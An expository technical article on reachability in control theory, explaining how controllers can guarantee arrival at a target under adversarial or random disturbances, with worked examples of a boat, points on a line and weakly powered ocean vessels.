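# Guarantees that a controlled system reaches its goal under adversarial or random disturbances

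## What it means to guarantee arrival

Control theory is the study of steering systems, such as a boat or a furnace, by choosing some of their inputs. Reachability is the part of control theory that studies which starting conditions allow a controller to bring the system to a desired condition, and how soon. With an exact model and no disturbances, an engineer can compute the one trajectory that a plan produces and check where it ends. With wind, noise or a deliberate opponent, the same plan leads to many possible trajectories, and a guarantee has to cover all of them, or all but a fraction whose probability the engineer can state. "Guaranteed to arrive" can therefore mean at least six different things, some much weaker than others.

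### A boat making for harbour

Take a small motorboat heading for a harbour. Its *state* is the list of numbers that describe it at one moment, here two coordinates for position and two for velocity. Once a minute the helmsman sets the rudder and throttle. That setting is the *control*, and it has a bound because the engine has a top power. Wind and current make up the *disturbance*, the input that the helmsman does not choose. The *target set*, G, is the patch of water inside the breakwater. With k counting the minutes, the model is

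x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), d(k)),

where x is the state, u the control, d the disturbance, and f the rule that turns these three into the next state. The *hitting time* τ is the first k at which x(k) lies in G, and τ = ∞ if the boat never gets there.

*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on combining machine learning with control, starts from the same equation and lists two common ways to describe the disturbance. An *adversarial* disturbance may take any value within a known bound at any step, while a *random* one follows a probability law. The random description requires more knowledge. For example, a harbourmaster may know that the current never exceeds two knots without knowing how often it runs at one and a half. In *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971) recommended bounds for this situation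 and for systems that must meet their tolerances with certainty.

If the helmsman works out a heading at the start and holds it, an unforeseen current that carries the boat sideways by 5 metres a minute will put it 300 metres off course after an hour. If the helmsman checks the position every minute and corrects it, the boat is never much more than 5 metres off, provided the engine is stronger than the current. Steering with these corrections is *feedback*, which means the control is a function of the present state, u(k) = π(x(k)). Engineers call π a policy or controller, and the boat together with its policy forms the *closed loop*. Every guarantee below applies to a closed loop from a particular starting state.

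### Who moves first

In the formulation of Bertsekas and Rhodes, the controller sees the state and picks u(k), and then Nature, which they treat as an active adversary, picks d(k) knowing u(k). A boat is guaranteed to reach the harbour in one step if *there is* a control u such that *for every* allowed disturbance d the next state lies in G. Swapping those two phrases gives a game that is easier for the controller, because it sees the gust before setting the rudder. An accurate wind sensor with a fast enough actuator would justify the swap, but most boats have neither.

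Work in continuous time also lets the disturbance respond to the control. *RAnGE* (2024) lets the control depend only on state and time, while the disturbance may also depend on the current control, but not on future controls. *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability* (2025) likewise gives the disturbance an "instantaneous advantage".

If the controller uses no randomness, letting the disturbance react to each control makes the guarantee no harder to achieve, even though real disturbances such as wind do not react. Anyone who knows the policy can compute every future control from the state, so the worst disturbance sequence is already as bad as one that an opponent chooses after seeing each move. *Concurrent Reachability Games*, by de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman, makes this point and uses a small game to show what changes when the controller chooses moves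 at random. In each round, one player throws a snowball at the left or the right window, and the other stands behind one of the two. A hit ends the game, and a miss leads to another round.

- If the thrower sees where the other player stands, the first throw hits.
- If the other player sees the throw coming, there may never be a hit.
- If both choose at the same moment and the thrower tosses a fair coin, each round brings a hit with probability 1/2 whatever the other player does. A hit then comes with probability one, after two rounds on average, though no number of rounds makes it certain.

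So the order of moves alone can turn a certain arrival into a merely probable one, or into none.

### Six guarantees

In the table, p is a probability strictly between 0 and 1, and P and E stand for probability and expected (average) value under the disturbance's probability distribution.

| Guarantee | Condition on the hitting time τ |
|---|---|
| Certain by time T (*bounded-time reach*) | τ ≤ T for every disturbance sequence within the bound |
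| Certain eventually (*sure eventual reach*) | τ < ∞ for every such sequence |
| Probability one with finite expected time | E[τ] < ∞ |
| Probability one (*almost-sure reach*) | P(τ < ∞) = 1 |
| Probability at least p by time T (a *deadline probability*) | P(τ ≤ T) ≥ p |
| Probability at least p eventually | P(τ < ∞) ≥ p |

Certain arrival by time T implies the other five guarantees, with an expected time of at most T. Certain eventual arrival implies arrival with probability one. Both statements assume that the random disturbance stays within the bound, but Gaussian noise can exceed any bound. A finite expected time also implies arrival with probability one, because any positive chance of never arriving would make the expected time infinite. Arrival with probability one and arrival by time T with probability at least p each imply eventual arrival with probability at least p.

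Every other implication fails. Five boats are enough to show it.

| Counterexample | What holds | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| The trip always takes two minutes and the deadline is one minute | Certain eventually; finite expected time | Both guarantees with a deadline |
| The tide, set once at the start, lets the boat cover a fraction h of the distance each minute, with h uniform over 0 < h ≤ 1 | Certain eventually | Certain by any T; finite expected time |
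| Each minute a fair coin decides whether the harbour gate opens | Finite expected time (two minutes) | Certain eventually |
| Each minute the boat drifts one length nearer or one length farther, with equal chance and no limit on how far out it may go | Probability one | Finite expected time |
| The boat gets in on the first minute with probability 0.9 and otherwise sinks | Probability 0.9 by minute one | Probability one |

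The tidal boat needs more than n minutes exactly when h < 1/n, which has probability 1/n. Its expected time is the sum of these probabilities over all n, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite. Yet the boat arrives by minute 10 with probability 0.9 and by minute 100 with probability 0.99. More generally, under one fixed probability law, P(τ ≤ T) approaches P(τ < ∞) as T grows. Arrival with probability one therefore implies that, for each p below one, some deadline is met with probability at least p, but it does not determine that deadline.

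That boat is certain to arrive, but not by any particular time, because its tide allows h to be as close to zero as one likes but not equal to zero. If the disturbance has only finitely many possible values at each step, certain arrival implies arrival by some fixed time. To see why, suppose that for every T some disturbance sequence of length T keeps the boat from arriving. These sequences form a tree of unlimited depth with finitely many branches at each fork. By König's lemma, the tree contains an infinite path, and along that path the boat never arrives, which contradicts the assumption that arrival is certain. For games with finitely many states, de Alfaro and colleagues give a specific bound, which is that where arrival is certain, the number of rounds need not exceed the number of states.

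Chance and an opponent can also act together. Computer scientists have studied this case in detail, with a program's halting as the target and an adversarial "scheduler" as the opponent. *Algorithmic Analysis of Qualitative and Quantitative Termination Problems for Affine Probabilistic Programs* (2015) defines the expected time as the smallest value that the helpful side can secure when the opponent tries to maximize it. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana (2023), in *Positive Almost-Sure Termination*, show that the expected time can be finite against each opponent even though no single number bounds it against all of them. In their example, the opponent may gamble as often as it likes. Each gamble ends the game in the other side's favour with probability 1/2, and otherwise quadruples a number that sets how much work remains. An opponent that plans n gambles leaves at least 4ⁿ steps of work with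 probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, so the expected time is at least 2ⁿ⁻¹. The expected time is finite for every n, but the opponent can make it arbitrarily large by choosing a larger n.

A guarantee of arrival with probability at least p, for every p below one, is also weaker than a guarantee with probability one. De Alfaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with a player who hides behind a hill and wants to run home past an opponent holding a single snowball. Running with probability ε in each round gets the player home with probability at least 1 − ε, whenever the opponent throws. No strategy achieves probability one, because if the opponent waits, the player must at some point run while the opponent still has the snowball and may throw it. A smaller ε lowers the risk but can lengthen the wait. With ε at 1 percent, an opponent who never throws keeps the player behind the hill for 100 rounds on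 average.

### From an average to a deadline

An average arrival time is often easier to compute than a deadline probability, and Markov's inequality converts one into the other. Pick a time T > 0. On runs where τ ≥ T, the hitting time is at least T. On all other runs it is at least zero. Averaging over all runs gives

E[τ] ≥ T · P(τ ≥ T), and so P(τ ≥ T) ≤ E[τ] / T.

If the boat takes 50 steps on average to reach harbour, the chance that it takes 500 or more is at most 50/500, or 10 percent. The average alone cannot give a tighter bound, because a boat that starts in harbour nine times out of ten and otherwise takes exactly 500 steps also averages 50, and its chance of taking 500 or more is exactly 10 percent.

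A much stronger bound holds if the mean remaining time is at most 50 from *every* state the boat can be in, whatever has happened before. By Markov's inequality, a boat still at sea has less than an even chance of being at sea 100 steps later. Over five such blocks of 100 steps, the probability of still being at sea falls below 1/32, about 3 percent, and each further block halves this bound. *Termination Analysis of Probabilistic Programs through Positivstellensatz's* (2016) defines a "concentration bound" by this kind of exponential decline.

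The expected hitting time must include runs that never arrive. If a boat arrives after ten minutes with probability 0.9 and sinks otherwise, its successful trips average ten minutes, but its expected hitting time is infinite. *On Certificates, Expected Runtimes, and Termination in Probabilistic Pushdown Automata* (2023) uses separate symbols for these two quantities, which are equal when arrival has probability one. Applying Markov's inequality to the ten-minute average would wrongly give at least a 99 percent chance of arrival before minute 1,000, when the boat has only a 90 percent chance of ever arriving.

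### Reaching, staying and avoiding

The hitting time records only the first entry into the harbour, so a boat that enters and then drifts out on the ebb still counts as having reached the target. To guarantee that the boat stays, an engineer needs an *invariant* set, which the closed-loop system never leaves once inside, whatever the allowed disturbance. Schoellig and colleagues stress that meeting a constraint at one moment does not ensure meeting it at the next, because from some permitted states no control can prevent a later violation.

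This makes "at time T" a different requirement from "by time T". Bertsekas and Rhodes require the state to be in the target at the final step. They treat keeping it inside a prescribed set at every step, which they call a target tube, as a separate problem. Papers still sometimes mix "at" and "by". *Spectral Koopman-Hopf Formula for Reachability with Adversary* (2026), for example, describes the controller's aim as entering the target by time T, but then characterises the states from which it can be there at time T. The two requirements are equivalent if the controller can keep the state in the target once it arrives. Otherwise, a calculation for "by time T" must also count trajectories that enter the target early and then leave. The lecture slides *Introduction to Reachability* do this by freezing each trajectory once it enters the target.

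It may be possible to keep a system in a region for any number of steps chosen in advance, but not forever. Bertsekas (1972) constructed an example in *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control*. This failure cannot occur under a compactness condition, which in ordinary space means that the relevant sets of states and controls are bounded and include their own edges. The tidal boat example also lacked compactness, because the range of h excluded its edge at zero.

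*Reach-avoid* adds a forbidden set, such as a reef, that the boat must not touch before it reaches the harbour. All six guarantees carry over if the model is altered so that a boat that touches the reef stays there forever, because arriving in the altered model is equivalent to arriving in the original without touching the reef.

### What a finite test can refute

If the guarantee is that the boat will arrive by minute 60, one trial in which it is still outside at minute 60 refutes the guarantee, as long as the wind and current stayed within the stated bound. If the guarantee is only that the boat will arrive eventually, a trial in which it is still outside after a week doesn't refute it.

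Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made this difference precise for computer programs. A *safety* property rules out some bad event, and any violation occurs at an identifiable point, after which nothing can repair it. A *liveness* property is one that every finite run can still go on to satisfy. "By minute 60" is a safety property, where the bad event is the boat being outside at minute 60. "Eventually" is a liveness property. Reach-avoid without a deadline combines the two, so a trial can refute the claim that the boat avoids the reef but not the claim that it eventually arrives.

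A model can disprove a guarantee of eventual arrival, which a trial cannot do. If the equations show that some allowed disturbance returns the boat to an earlier state under the same policy, that disturbance can repeat the loop forever, so arrival is not guaranteed. This conclusion is only as reliable as the equations.

To test a probabilistic guarantee, an engineer has to count late boats over repeated trials, because a single late boat is consistent with the guarantee. If the chance of arriving by minute 60 is at least 99 percent, five or more late boats in 20 independent trials would occur less than once in 700,000 such series, so that result would justify rejecting the claim. Without a deadline, this test no longer works, because any boat still at sea when the trial ends might yet arrive.

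## A point on a line pushed by an opponent

A point on a line is the simplest system in which a controller and an opponent push against each other. Its state x is a single number, the target is the interval |x| ≤ 1, and each step follows

x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) + d(k), with |u(k)| ≤ 1 and |d(k)| ≤ 0.6.

The controller sees x and picks u, and then the opponent picks d. Outside the target, the best policy is to push toward zero at full strength, with u = −1 for positive x and u = +1 for negative x. Inside the target, u = −x cancels the position, and the disturbance then leaves the point within 0.6 of zero, so a point that reaches the target can stay there. The problem is symmetric about zero, so the examples below start at a positive x.

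### The margin of control over disturbance

The point moves toward the target by at least 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 per step, whatever the opponent does. This difference is the *control margin*. From x = 10, the point must travel 9 units to reach the target. Twenty-two steps of 0.4 cover only 8.8 units, so the worst case is 23 steps. An opponent who always pushes outward at full strength forces the point to take all 23.

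For any disturbance bound D < 1, the worst case is 9/(1 − D) steps, rounded up, which is 90 steps at D = 0.9 and 900 at D = 0.99. At D = 1 the margin is zero, so the opponent can cancel every u by choosing d = −u and keep the point from moving.

If d is instead random, drawn independently at each step from a uniform distribution between −0.6 and 0.6, the same controller moves the point an average of 1 unit toward the target per step. By Wald's identity, the average distance covered on arrival equals the average step multiplied by the average number of steps. The last step starts above 1 and is at most 1.6 long, so the point lands between −0.6 and 1, having covered between 9 and 10.6 units. The expected hitting time is therefore between 9 and 10.6 steps, or about 9.56 using a standard approximation for the overshoot.

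If the noise is uniform between −1 and 1, the same argument gives a mean between 9 and 11 steps, and the approximation gives about 9.67. Raising D from 0.6 to 1 thus lengthens the average trip by about a tenth of a step, but in the worst case the point never arrives, whereas before it took 23 steps. The disturbance sequences that block arrival still exist, but together they have probability zero. The mean stays finite because the control steadily pulls the point toward the goal. Without such a pull, noise can make the mean infinite, as it did for the drifting boat.

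A positive margin does not guarantee reaching the target if the target is too narrow. If the target shrinks to |x| ≤ 0.5 and D stays at 0.6, the opponent can push the point to at least 0.6 from zero wherever the controller aims, and so can keep a point that starts outside from ever entering. Allowing larger values of u would not help. If the controller could see each disturbance before choosing u, however, it would bring the point in from any distance. The outcome from every start outside this target therefore depends on who moves first. Bertsekas and Rhodes found that pursuit games can also have positions from which neither capture nor escape is certain until the rules fix who moves first.

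### Working backwards from the target

The count of 23 steps came from following one trajectory forwards. With more dimensions there are too many trajectories to follow, and Bertsekas and Rhodes work backwards from the target instead. Let R₀ be the target and Rₙ the set of states from which the controller can be sure of being in the target n steps later. For the point on a line, each backward step has two parts:

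- Shrink Rₙ to the set S of positions z such that z + d lies in Rₙ for *every* allowed d.
- Let Rₙ₊₁ be the set of states x such that x + u lies in S for *some* allowed u.

For other systems with additive disturbances, f(x, u) replaces x + u. Here, the first interval runs from −1 to 1. In each round, the shrinking step removes 0.6 at each end and the widening step adds 1, so each end moves out by the control margin of 0.4. Rₙ is therefore the interval |x| ≤ 1 + 0.4n, and R₂₃ is the first to contain 10.

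Bertsekas and Rhodes prove that the recursion is exact, meaning that the controller can force the outcome from any state in Rₙ and the opponent can prevent it from any state outside Rₙ. To cover arrival *by* step n as well as *at* step n, one adds the target back in at every round, which changes nothing here because R₁ already contains it. Mitchell (2020), in *A Robust Controlled Backward Reach Tube with Analytic Solution*, uses the term "robust controlled backward reach tube" for the set of states that a controller can bring into the target at some time in a given interval, whatever the adversarial input. In continuous time, a partial differential equation replaces the recursion.

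For linear systems whose sets have flat faces, a computer can compute the two steps exactly. For other shapes, Bertsekas and Rhodes judged exact calculation extremely difficult, if not infeasible, and fitted ellipsoids inside the true sets. A starting point inside the ellipsoid is safe to accept, but the method rejects some good starting points outside it. The same recursion is still in use. *Set-based Optimal, Robust, and Resilient Control with Applications to Autonomous Precision Landing* (2025) applies it to landing vehicles, and *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) computes sets inside the true ones to guide the training of neural controllers.

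The opponent's problem has a recursion too. To prevent arrival, the opponent must keep the state outside the target forever, and *Infinite Time Reachability* is about keeping a state in a region. The procedure starts with the whole region and repeatedly deletes the states from which the player trying to stay cannot be sure of remaining in what is left. A player can stay in a set forever from every starting state in it exactly when this operation deletes nothing from the set. The deletions may never stop on a continuous line, but they must stop after finitely many rounds if the system has finitely many states, as *Real-Time Synthesis of Robust Controlled Invariant Sets for Monotone Systems* (2026) proves for a controller that has to remain in a safe region.

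### Three zones on an unstable line

Now let the point drift away from zero by itself, as a tipping broomstick does:

x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k) + d(k),

with the original bounds of 1 and 0.6 and the original target. The controller uses u = −1.2x where its strength allows and full strength elsewhere. At each step the instability pushes the point outward by 0.2x, which grows with distance, while the control margin stays at 0.4. The two are equal at x = 2.

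The controller wins if x starts below 2. Against the worst disturbance, the next state is 1.2x − 0.4, so the gap 2 − x grows by a factor of 1.2 per step. The point reaches the goal once the gap is at least 1. A point starting at 1.9 takes up to 13 steps, because its gap starts at 0.1 and 0.1 × 1.2ⁿ first reaches 1 at n = 13.

A point that starts at x = 8 or beyond never reaches the goal. The outward push there is at least 1.6, and the inward push is at most 1.6, with 1 from the control and 0.6 from the disturbance when it helps as much as it can.

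Between 2 and 8, the outcome depends on the disturbance. An opponent can drive the point away forever, and a sufficiently helpful run of disturbances brings it in. If d is uniform, one can calculate the odds. Measure the position from the midpoint as y = x − 5, so that y(k+1) = 1.2y(k) + d(k) under full control. Dividing by 1.2 at every step gives

y(n)/1.2ⁿ = y(0) + d(0)/1.2 + d(1)/1.2² + … + d(n−1)/1.2ⁿ.

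The point reaches the goal if the right-hand side tends to a negative number and escapes if it tends to a positive one. Early disturbances matter most because the instability has longer to amplify them. The weighted sum of the disturbances can lie anywhere between −3 and 3, but its standard deviation is only about 0.52, so for most of the middle zone the outcome is nearly certain from the start.

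| Start | Against an opponent | With uniform noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | Arrives within 13 steps | Arrives within 13 steps |
| 2 | Opponent can block forever | Arrives with probability one |
| 3 | Opponent can block forever | Arrives with probability above 99.9% |
| 4 | Opponent can block forever | Arrives with probability about 97% |
| 5 | Opponent can block forever | Arrives with probability 50% |
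| 6 | Opponent can block forever | Arrives with probability about 3% |
| 8 | Never arrives | Never arrives |

If the point starts at exactly 2, its arrival is almost sure under uniform noise but not sure, because an opponent can hold it there by choosing d = 0.6 every time. Under uniform noise, d equals exactly 0.6 with probability zero, and any smaller value moves the point below 2, from where arrival is certain.

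*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) draws a similar distinction, for systems under a fixed neural controller, between states that *must* reach the target and states that *may* reach it. In this example, the "must" set is |x| < 2 and the "may" set is |x| < 8. An approximation of the "must" set has to lie within the true set, because otherwise it would include starting points from which an opponent can win.

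The edge of the certain zone lies at 5(1 − D), so it moves inward quickly as the disturbance grows. At D = 0.7 it is at 1.5. At D = 0.8 it coincides with the edge of the target, so no starting point outside the target is certain to reach it. In *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances*, Trodden, Maestre and Ishii (2025) derive conditions under which no policy can hold a linear system in a given region. For this line, no policy can do so once D exceeds the control bound divided by the growth factor, 1/1.2 ≈ 0.83, however large the region is.

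The best the controller can do is aim for zero, and the opponent then pushes the point out to D. If 1.2D exceeds 1, the controller can no longer cancel the position, and the point moves farther out at every step. One application Trodden and colleagues have in mind is an attacker who injects false data into the control signal. An attacker would need a strength of 1 to cancel the control, but can manage with less on an unstable system because the instability also drives the system away from zero.

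### From certain arrival to a fixed deadline

The closer a start is to the edge at 2, the more steps it can take to reach the goal. A start 0.1 inside the edge takes up to 13 steps, one 0.001 inside takes up to 38, and one a millionth inside takes up to 76. No single bound on the number of steps covers the whole zone, although each start in it has its own. The backward recursion gives the same result, since Rₙ is the interval |x| ≤ 2 − 1/1.2ⁿ, whose endpoints approach ±2 without reaching them.

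When disturbances take finitely many values, König's lemma implies that a system certain to reach the target from a given start does so by some fixed time, whatever the disturbances. The disturbances on the line take infinitely many values, but compactness can give the same result. The argument uses three assumptions about the closed loop x(k+1) = F(x(k), d(k)). F is continuous, so nearby inputs give nearby next states. The set of allowed disturbances is compact, so it includes its edges. The target G is open, so it contains none of its edges.

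**Theorem.** Suppose the system reaches the target from every starting point in a compact set K, whatever the disturbance sequence. Then there is a number N such that it always reaches the target from K within N steps.

To prove it, let Vₙ be the set of states from which the system is certain to reach G within n steps. Then V₀ = G, and Vₙ₊₁ consists of G and every state x such that F(x, d) is in Vₙ for every d.

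1. *Each Vₙ is open.* V₀ is open by assumption. Suppose Vₙ is open and x is a state from which every d leads into Vₙ. Each of these next states has some room around it inside Vₙ. Because F is continuous and the set of disturbances is compact, there is a smallest amount of room, and it is above zero. A small enough change in x therefore keeps every next state in Vₙ, so Vₙ₊₁ is open as well.
2. *From a state outside every Vₙ, the opponent can block forever.* Take such a state x. For each n, some disturbance dₙ leads from x to a state outside Vₙ. By compactness, a subsequence of these disturbances converges to an allowed disturbance d\*. Suppose F(x, d\*) were in some Vₘ. Because Vₘ is open, F(x, dₙ) would also lie in Vₘ for some n larger than m, and so in Vₙ, which contains Vₘ. That contradicts the choice of dₙ. Playing d\* therefore leads to another state outside every Vₙ, and the opponent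 can repeat the argument there.
3. *One n is enough for K.* By step 2, every state in K lies in some Vₙ. The sets Vₙ are open and each contains the one before, so by compactness a single one of them contains all of K. ∎

The target |x| ≤ 1 includes its endpoints, but removing them changes none of the step counts for the unstable line. The theorem therefore gives a common bound for all starts with, for example, |x| ≤ 1.999, which is 38 steps. It doesn't give a common bound for |x| < 2, because that set is not compact.

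Mironchenko (2017), in *Uniform weak attractivity and criteria for practical global asymptotic stability*, states a continuous-time counterpart for ordinary differential equations. Suppose the disturbances come from a compact set and every trajectory eventually comes arbitrarily close to a particular bounded set. Then, for each required closeness, there is a single time limit by which every trajectory starting within a given distance of the set has come that close.

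The target has to be open because a closed one can contain an isolated point, which the state reaches only by landing on it exactly. Suppose x doubles at each step, with no disturbance, and the target is x = 0 together with every x ≥ 1. Every start from 0 to 1 reaches the target, and 0 is already in it, but a start at 1/2ⁿ takes n steps, so no single time limit works for all of them. *Singularly Perturbed Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2023) concentrates on open targets for this kind of reason, to get hitting times that are uniform over compact sets of starts.

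Compactness of the starting set is also harder to get when the state is not a finite list of numbers. In a system with delays, the state includes a function that records the recent past, and a bounded set of functions need not be compact. *For time-invariant delay systems, global asymptotic stability does not imply uniform global attractivity* (2024) constructs a delay system in which every trajectory converges to zero, but for any time limit, some trajectory that starts within distance 2 of zero takes longer to come within distance 1/2 and stay there.

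### An opponent who sets the speed

The theorem also fails if the set of disturbances leaves out part of its boundary, as the tidal boat's did. Suppose the point starts at x = 10 and the opponent chooses a speed v once, at the start, from the range 0 < v ≤ 1. The point then moves toward the target by v at every step. It reaches the target after 9/v steps, rounded up, so the opponent can make it miss any deadline of N steps by choosing v below 9/N.

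Adding the missing value v = 0 would make the set of speeds compact, but the point could then stand still and might never arrive. Requiring a minimum speed solves this problem. If v is at least 0.01, the point arrives within 900 steps.

It matters that the opponent commits to one speed. An opponent who could choose a new positive speed at every step could choose 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. These add up to only 2, so the point would never cover the 9 units.

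In Mironchenko's continuous-time version, x shrinks at the rate x/(|d| + 1), where the disturbance d may be any size. The opponent can make the approach to zero as slow as they like by choosing a large d, but for each bounded disturbance the point still comes arbitrarily close to zero.

### A learned controller with a jump

A typical neural network that outputs the control directly is a continuous function of the state, so the theorem can apply to it. Jumps appear when a network scores a short list of actions and the controller takes the highest-scoring one, or when software switches between two networks.

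In this version of the unstable line example, the engine can push with strength up to 2.5. A learned controller pushes with strength 1 when the point is outside the target but below 2, and with strength 2.5 when it is at 2 or beyond. From x = 3.25, the next state is 1.2 × 3.25 − 2.5 + d = 1.4 + d, which lies between 0.8 and 2.

| First disturbance | Next state | Further steps in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
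| 0.6 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.599999 | 1.999999 | 76 |
| 0.599 | 1.999 | 38 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 13 |

Every disturbance sequence leads to the target. From exactly 2, the strong push takes the point there in one step, and from anywhere below 2, the weak push eventually does. But no deadline covers all sequences, even from this single start, because the first disturbance can put the point as close below 2 as the opponent likes. The disturbance set is compact and the target may be open, so continuity is the only missing condition. The proof fails at step 1 because the point is certain to reach the target within one step from 2 but not from states just below it, so V₁ is not open.

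Random testing would probably miss this. With uniform noise, the first disturbance leaves the point less than 0.001 below the jump in fewer than one run in 1,000, and a long delay also requires the later disturbances to be unfavourable.

A jump in the controller doesn't always destroy the bound. If the same controller switched to the strong push at 1.9 instead of 2, it would still be discontinuous, but every run from 3.25 would end within 14 steps. However, when the controller is discontinuous, certain arrival doesn't imply a deadline, so the deadline needs its own proof. One way to prove it is to find a non-negative function of the state that falls by at least a fixed amount at every step outside the target. The function's starting value limits how many times it can fall, and this argument doesn't require continuity. *Anti-windup-like Compensator Synthesis for Discrete-Time Quantized Control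 Systems* (2022) uses such a function for controllers whose signals take discrete values.

Another way is to treat the network's errors as extra disturbance. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) takes a controller that already tolerates a certain error, trains a network to imitate it, and certifies that the network stays within that error. On the original line, if the network's control is always within 0.1 of the ideal control, the margin is 0.3 and the worst case from x = 10 rises from 23 steps to 30. On the unstable line, with the original bounds, the same error moves the edge of the certain zone from 2 to 1.5. Both results hold even if the network has jumps, as long as the error bound holds at every state the system visits.

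Without such an allowance, the margin for error may be zero. *Examples of zero robustness in constrained model predictive control* (Grimm, Messina and colleagues, 2003) gives examples of controllers that plan several steps ahead and replan at each step. In these examples, the closed loop converges when there is no disturbance, but arbitrarily small disturbances can stop it from converging.

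## A vessel weaker than the currents that carry it

On the line, a point outside the target was certain to arrive only if the control was stronger than the disturbance. Some ocean vessels are deliberately built with motors too weak to meet this condition. The power needed to push a hull through water grows with the cube of its speed, so moving at a tenth of the speed takes a thousandth of the power. *Navigating Underactuated Agents by Hitchhiking Forecast Flows* (Wiggert, Doshi and colleagues, 2022) studies vessels that save power this way, such as floating seaweed farms. Currents supply most of the motion, and a small motor nudges the vessel from one current into another.

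*Stranding Risk for Underactuated Vessels in Complex Ocean Currents* (Doering, Wiggert and colleagues, 2023) simulates a vessel with a top speed of 0.1 m/s under its own power in coastal waters where currents reach 1.4 m/s. The typical forecast error is about 0.2 m/s, twice the vessel's own speed. The paper concludes that no controller can guarantee the vessel's safety against the worst forecast errors. An equation from the theory of pursuit games explains why.

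### The value function

The vessel's position x changes at the rate

dx/dt = v(x, t) + u + d,

where v is the forecast current, u is the vessel's velocity through the water, with length at most u_max, and d is the forecast error, with length at most d_max. The model ignores inertia, so the position is the whole state.

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* is the continuous-time version of working backwards from the target. It computes a function, rather than a sequence of sets, and the function's sign shows whether a position is in the set. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, a tutorial by Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), explains the method, which applies to the vessel as follows.

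1. Choose a function g(x) that is zero or negative exactly when x is in the target. The distance to the target's edge will do, with a minus sign inside.
2. Fix a final time T and score each voyage by g(x(T)). The controller wants a low score and the opponent, who chooses d, wants a high one.
3. Let V(x, t) be the score when the vessel is at x at time t and both sides play as well as possible from then on. This is the *value function*. The controller can force the vessel to be in the target at time T exactly when V(x, t) ≤ 0.
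4. At the final time nothing remains to play for, so V(x, T) = g(x). Starting from there, compute V at earlier and earlier times.

*Reach-Avoid Differential Games Based on Invariant Generation* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2018) traces the study of such games to Rufus Isaacs's work on military pursuit at the RAND Corporation in the early 1950s. In a pursuit game, the pursuer's goal is to capture the evader. Here the vessel corresponds to the pursuer and the forecast error to the evader.

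For step 4, consider a short time h. The value now equals the value a moment later, after both sides have made their best moves:

V(x, t) = min over u, max over d, of V(x + h(v + u + d), t + h).

When h is small, the right-hand V is close to V(x, t) + h[∂V/∂t + ∇V · (v + u + d)]. The gradient ∇V is the vector that points in the direction in which V rises fastest, and its length |∇V| is the steepness of the rise. Subtracting V(x, t) from both sides and dividing by h gives the *Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation*:

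∂V/∂t + min over u, max over d, of ∇V · (v + u + d) = 0.

The controller does best by pushing straight down the slope, which contributes −u_max|∇V|. The opponent does best by pushing straight up it, which contributes +d_max|∇V|. The equation becomes

∂V/∂t + v · ∇V − (u_max − d_max)|∇V| = 0.

The second term describes drift with the forecast current. In the third term, u_max − d_max is the same control margin as on the line, but it now acts in every direction.

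V often has kinks. For example, it has no gradient where the routes to the left and right of an island take equally long. Mathematicians handle this by adding a small smoothing term to the equation and letting it shrink to zero. The limit is called the *viscosity solution*. *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games* (Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin, 2005) proves that the reachable set is exactly the region where this solution is zero or negative.

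So far the vessel has had to be in the target *at* time T. Margellos and Lygeros (2009), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Reach-Avoid Differential Games*, allow it to arrive *by* time T by giving the controller an imaginary brake that can stop the whole system, including the current. This replaces everything after ∂V/∂t in the equation with the smaller of zero and its old value. V can then only fall or stay the same as the calculation moves back in time, so a position that has joined the set stays in it.

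### Reacting without foresight

In continuous time the two sides don't take turns, so a *non-anticipative strategy* lets one side react to the other without foresight. It assigns a response to every possible input signal from the other side, and if two of those signals are identical up to some moment, the responses must be identical up to that moment too.

Margellos and Lygeros give this advantage to the controller, while Bansal and colleagues give it to the disturbance. For the vessel, both choices lead to the same equation because the control and the disturbance appear in separate terms of a sum, so minimising first or maximising first gives the same number. Xue and colleagues call this equality the Isaacs condition. The last move decided the outcome for the narrow target on the line because its push lasted a whole step, whereas in continuous time that push has no duration.

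The condition fails when the two inputs interact. If the velocity were the product u × d, with each side choosing +1 or −1, whichever side reacted to the other could pick the direction of travel.

### When the disturbance is stronger

Suppose first that the forecast current is the same everywhere. As we go back in time from T, the set of winning positions shifts upstream at the speed of the current, and its edge moves outward at u_max − d_max, the vessel's maximum speed minus the maximum forecast error. The set grows without limit if this difference is positive and shrinks if it is negative.

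The target in the simulations is a circle with a radius of 0.1 degrees, about 11 km. With u_max = 0.1 m/s and d_max = 0.2 m/s, the radius of the winning set shrinks at 0.1 m/s, or 8.6 km per day, going backward from the final time. If the vessel has more than about 31 hours left, the set is empty and no starting position can guarantee that it will be in the target at the final time. The simulated missions needed at least five days.

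Requiring the vessel to arrive by the deadline, rather than exactly at it, helps a little, because the current can sweep the vessel into the target. In a uniform current of 0.5 m/s, the starting points that guarantee arrival form a tapering strip that ends about 56 km upstream of the target's centre. From beyond the tip, the opponent can push the vessel past the target on either side. Real currents vary from place to place, slowing the shrinkage where they converge and speeding it up where they spread apart.

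Even with a perfect forecast, the vessel can reach only a narrow wedge of sea downstream, because in the same 0.5 m/s current its motor can bend its course by at most 11.5 degrees. If it misses the target, it cannot return against the current and has to find another one that leads back.

Avoiding the shore indefinitely would require an invariant set clear of shallow water. Doering and colleagues point out that no such set exists for this vessel under realistic forecast errors.

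### The cost of a grid

A computer usually solves the equation by storing V at every point on a grid and updating it backwards in time. With 100 points along each dimension, two dimensions need 10,000 values, four need 100 million and six need a trillion. Georgia Tech's *Reachability Theory* puts the practical limit at three or four dimensions.

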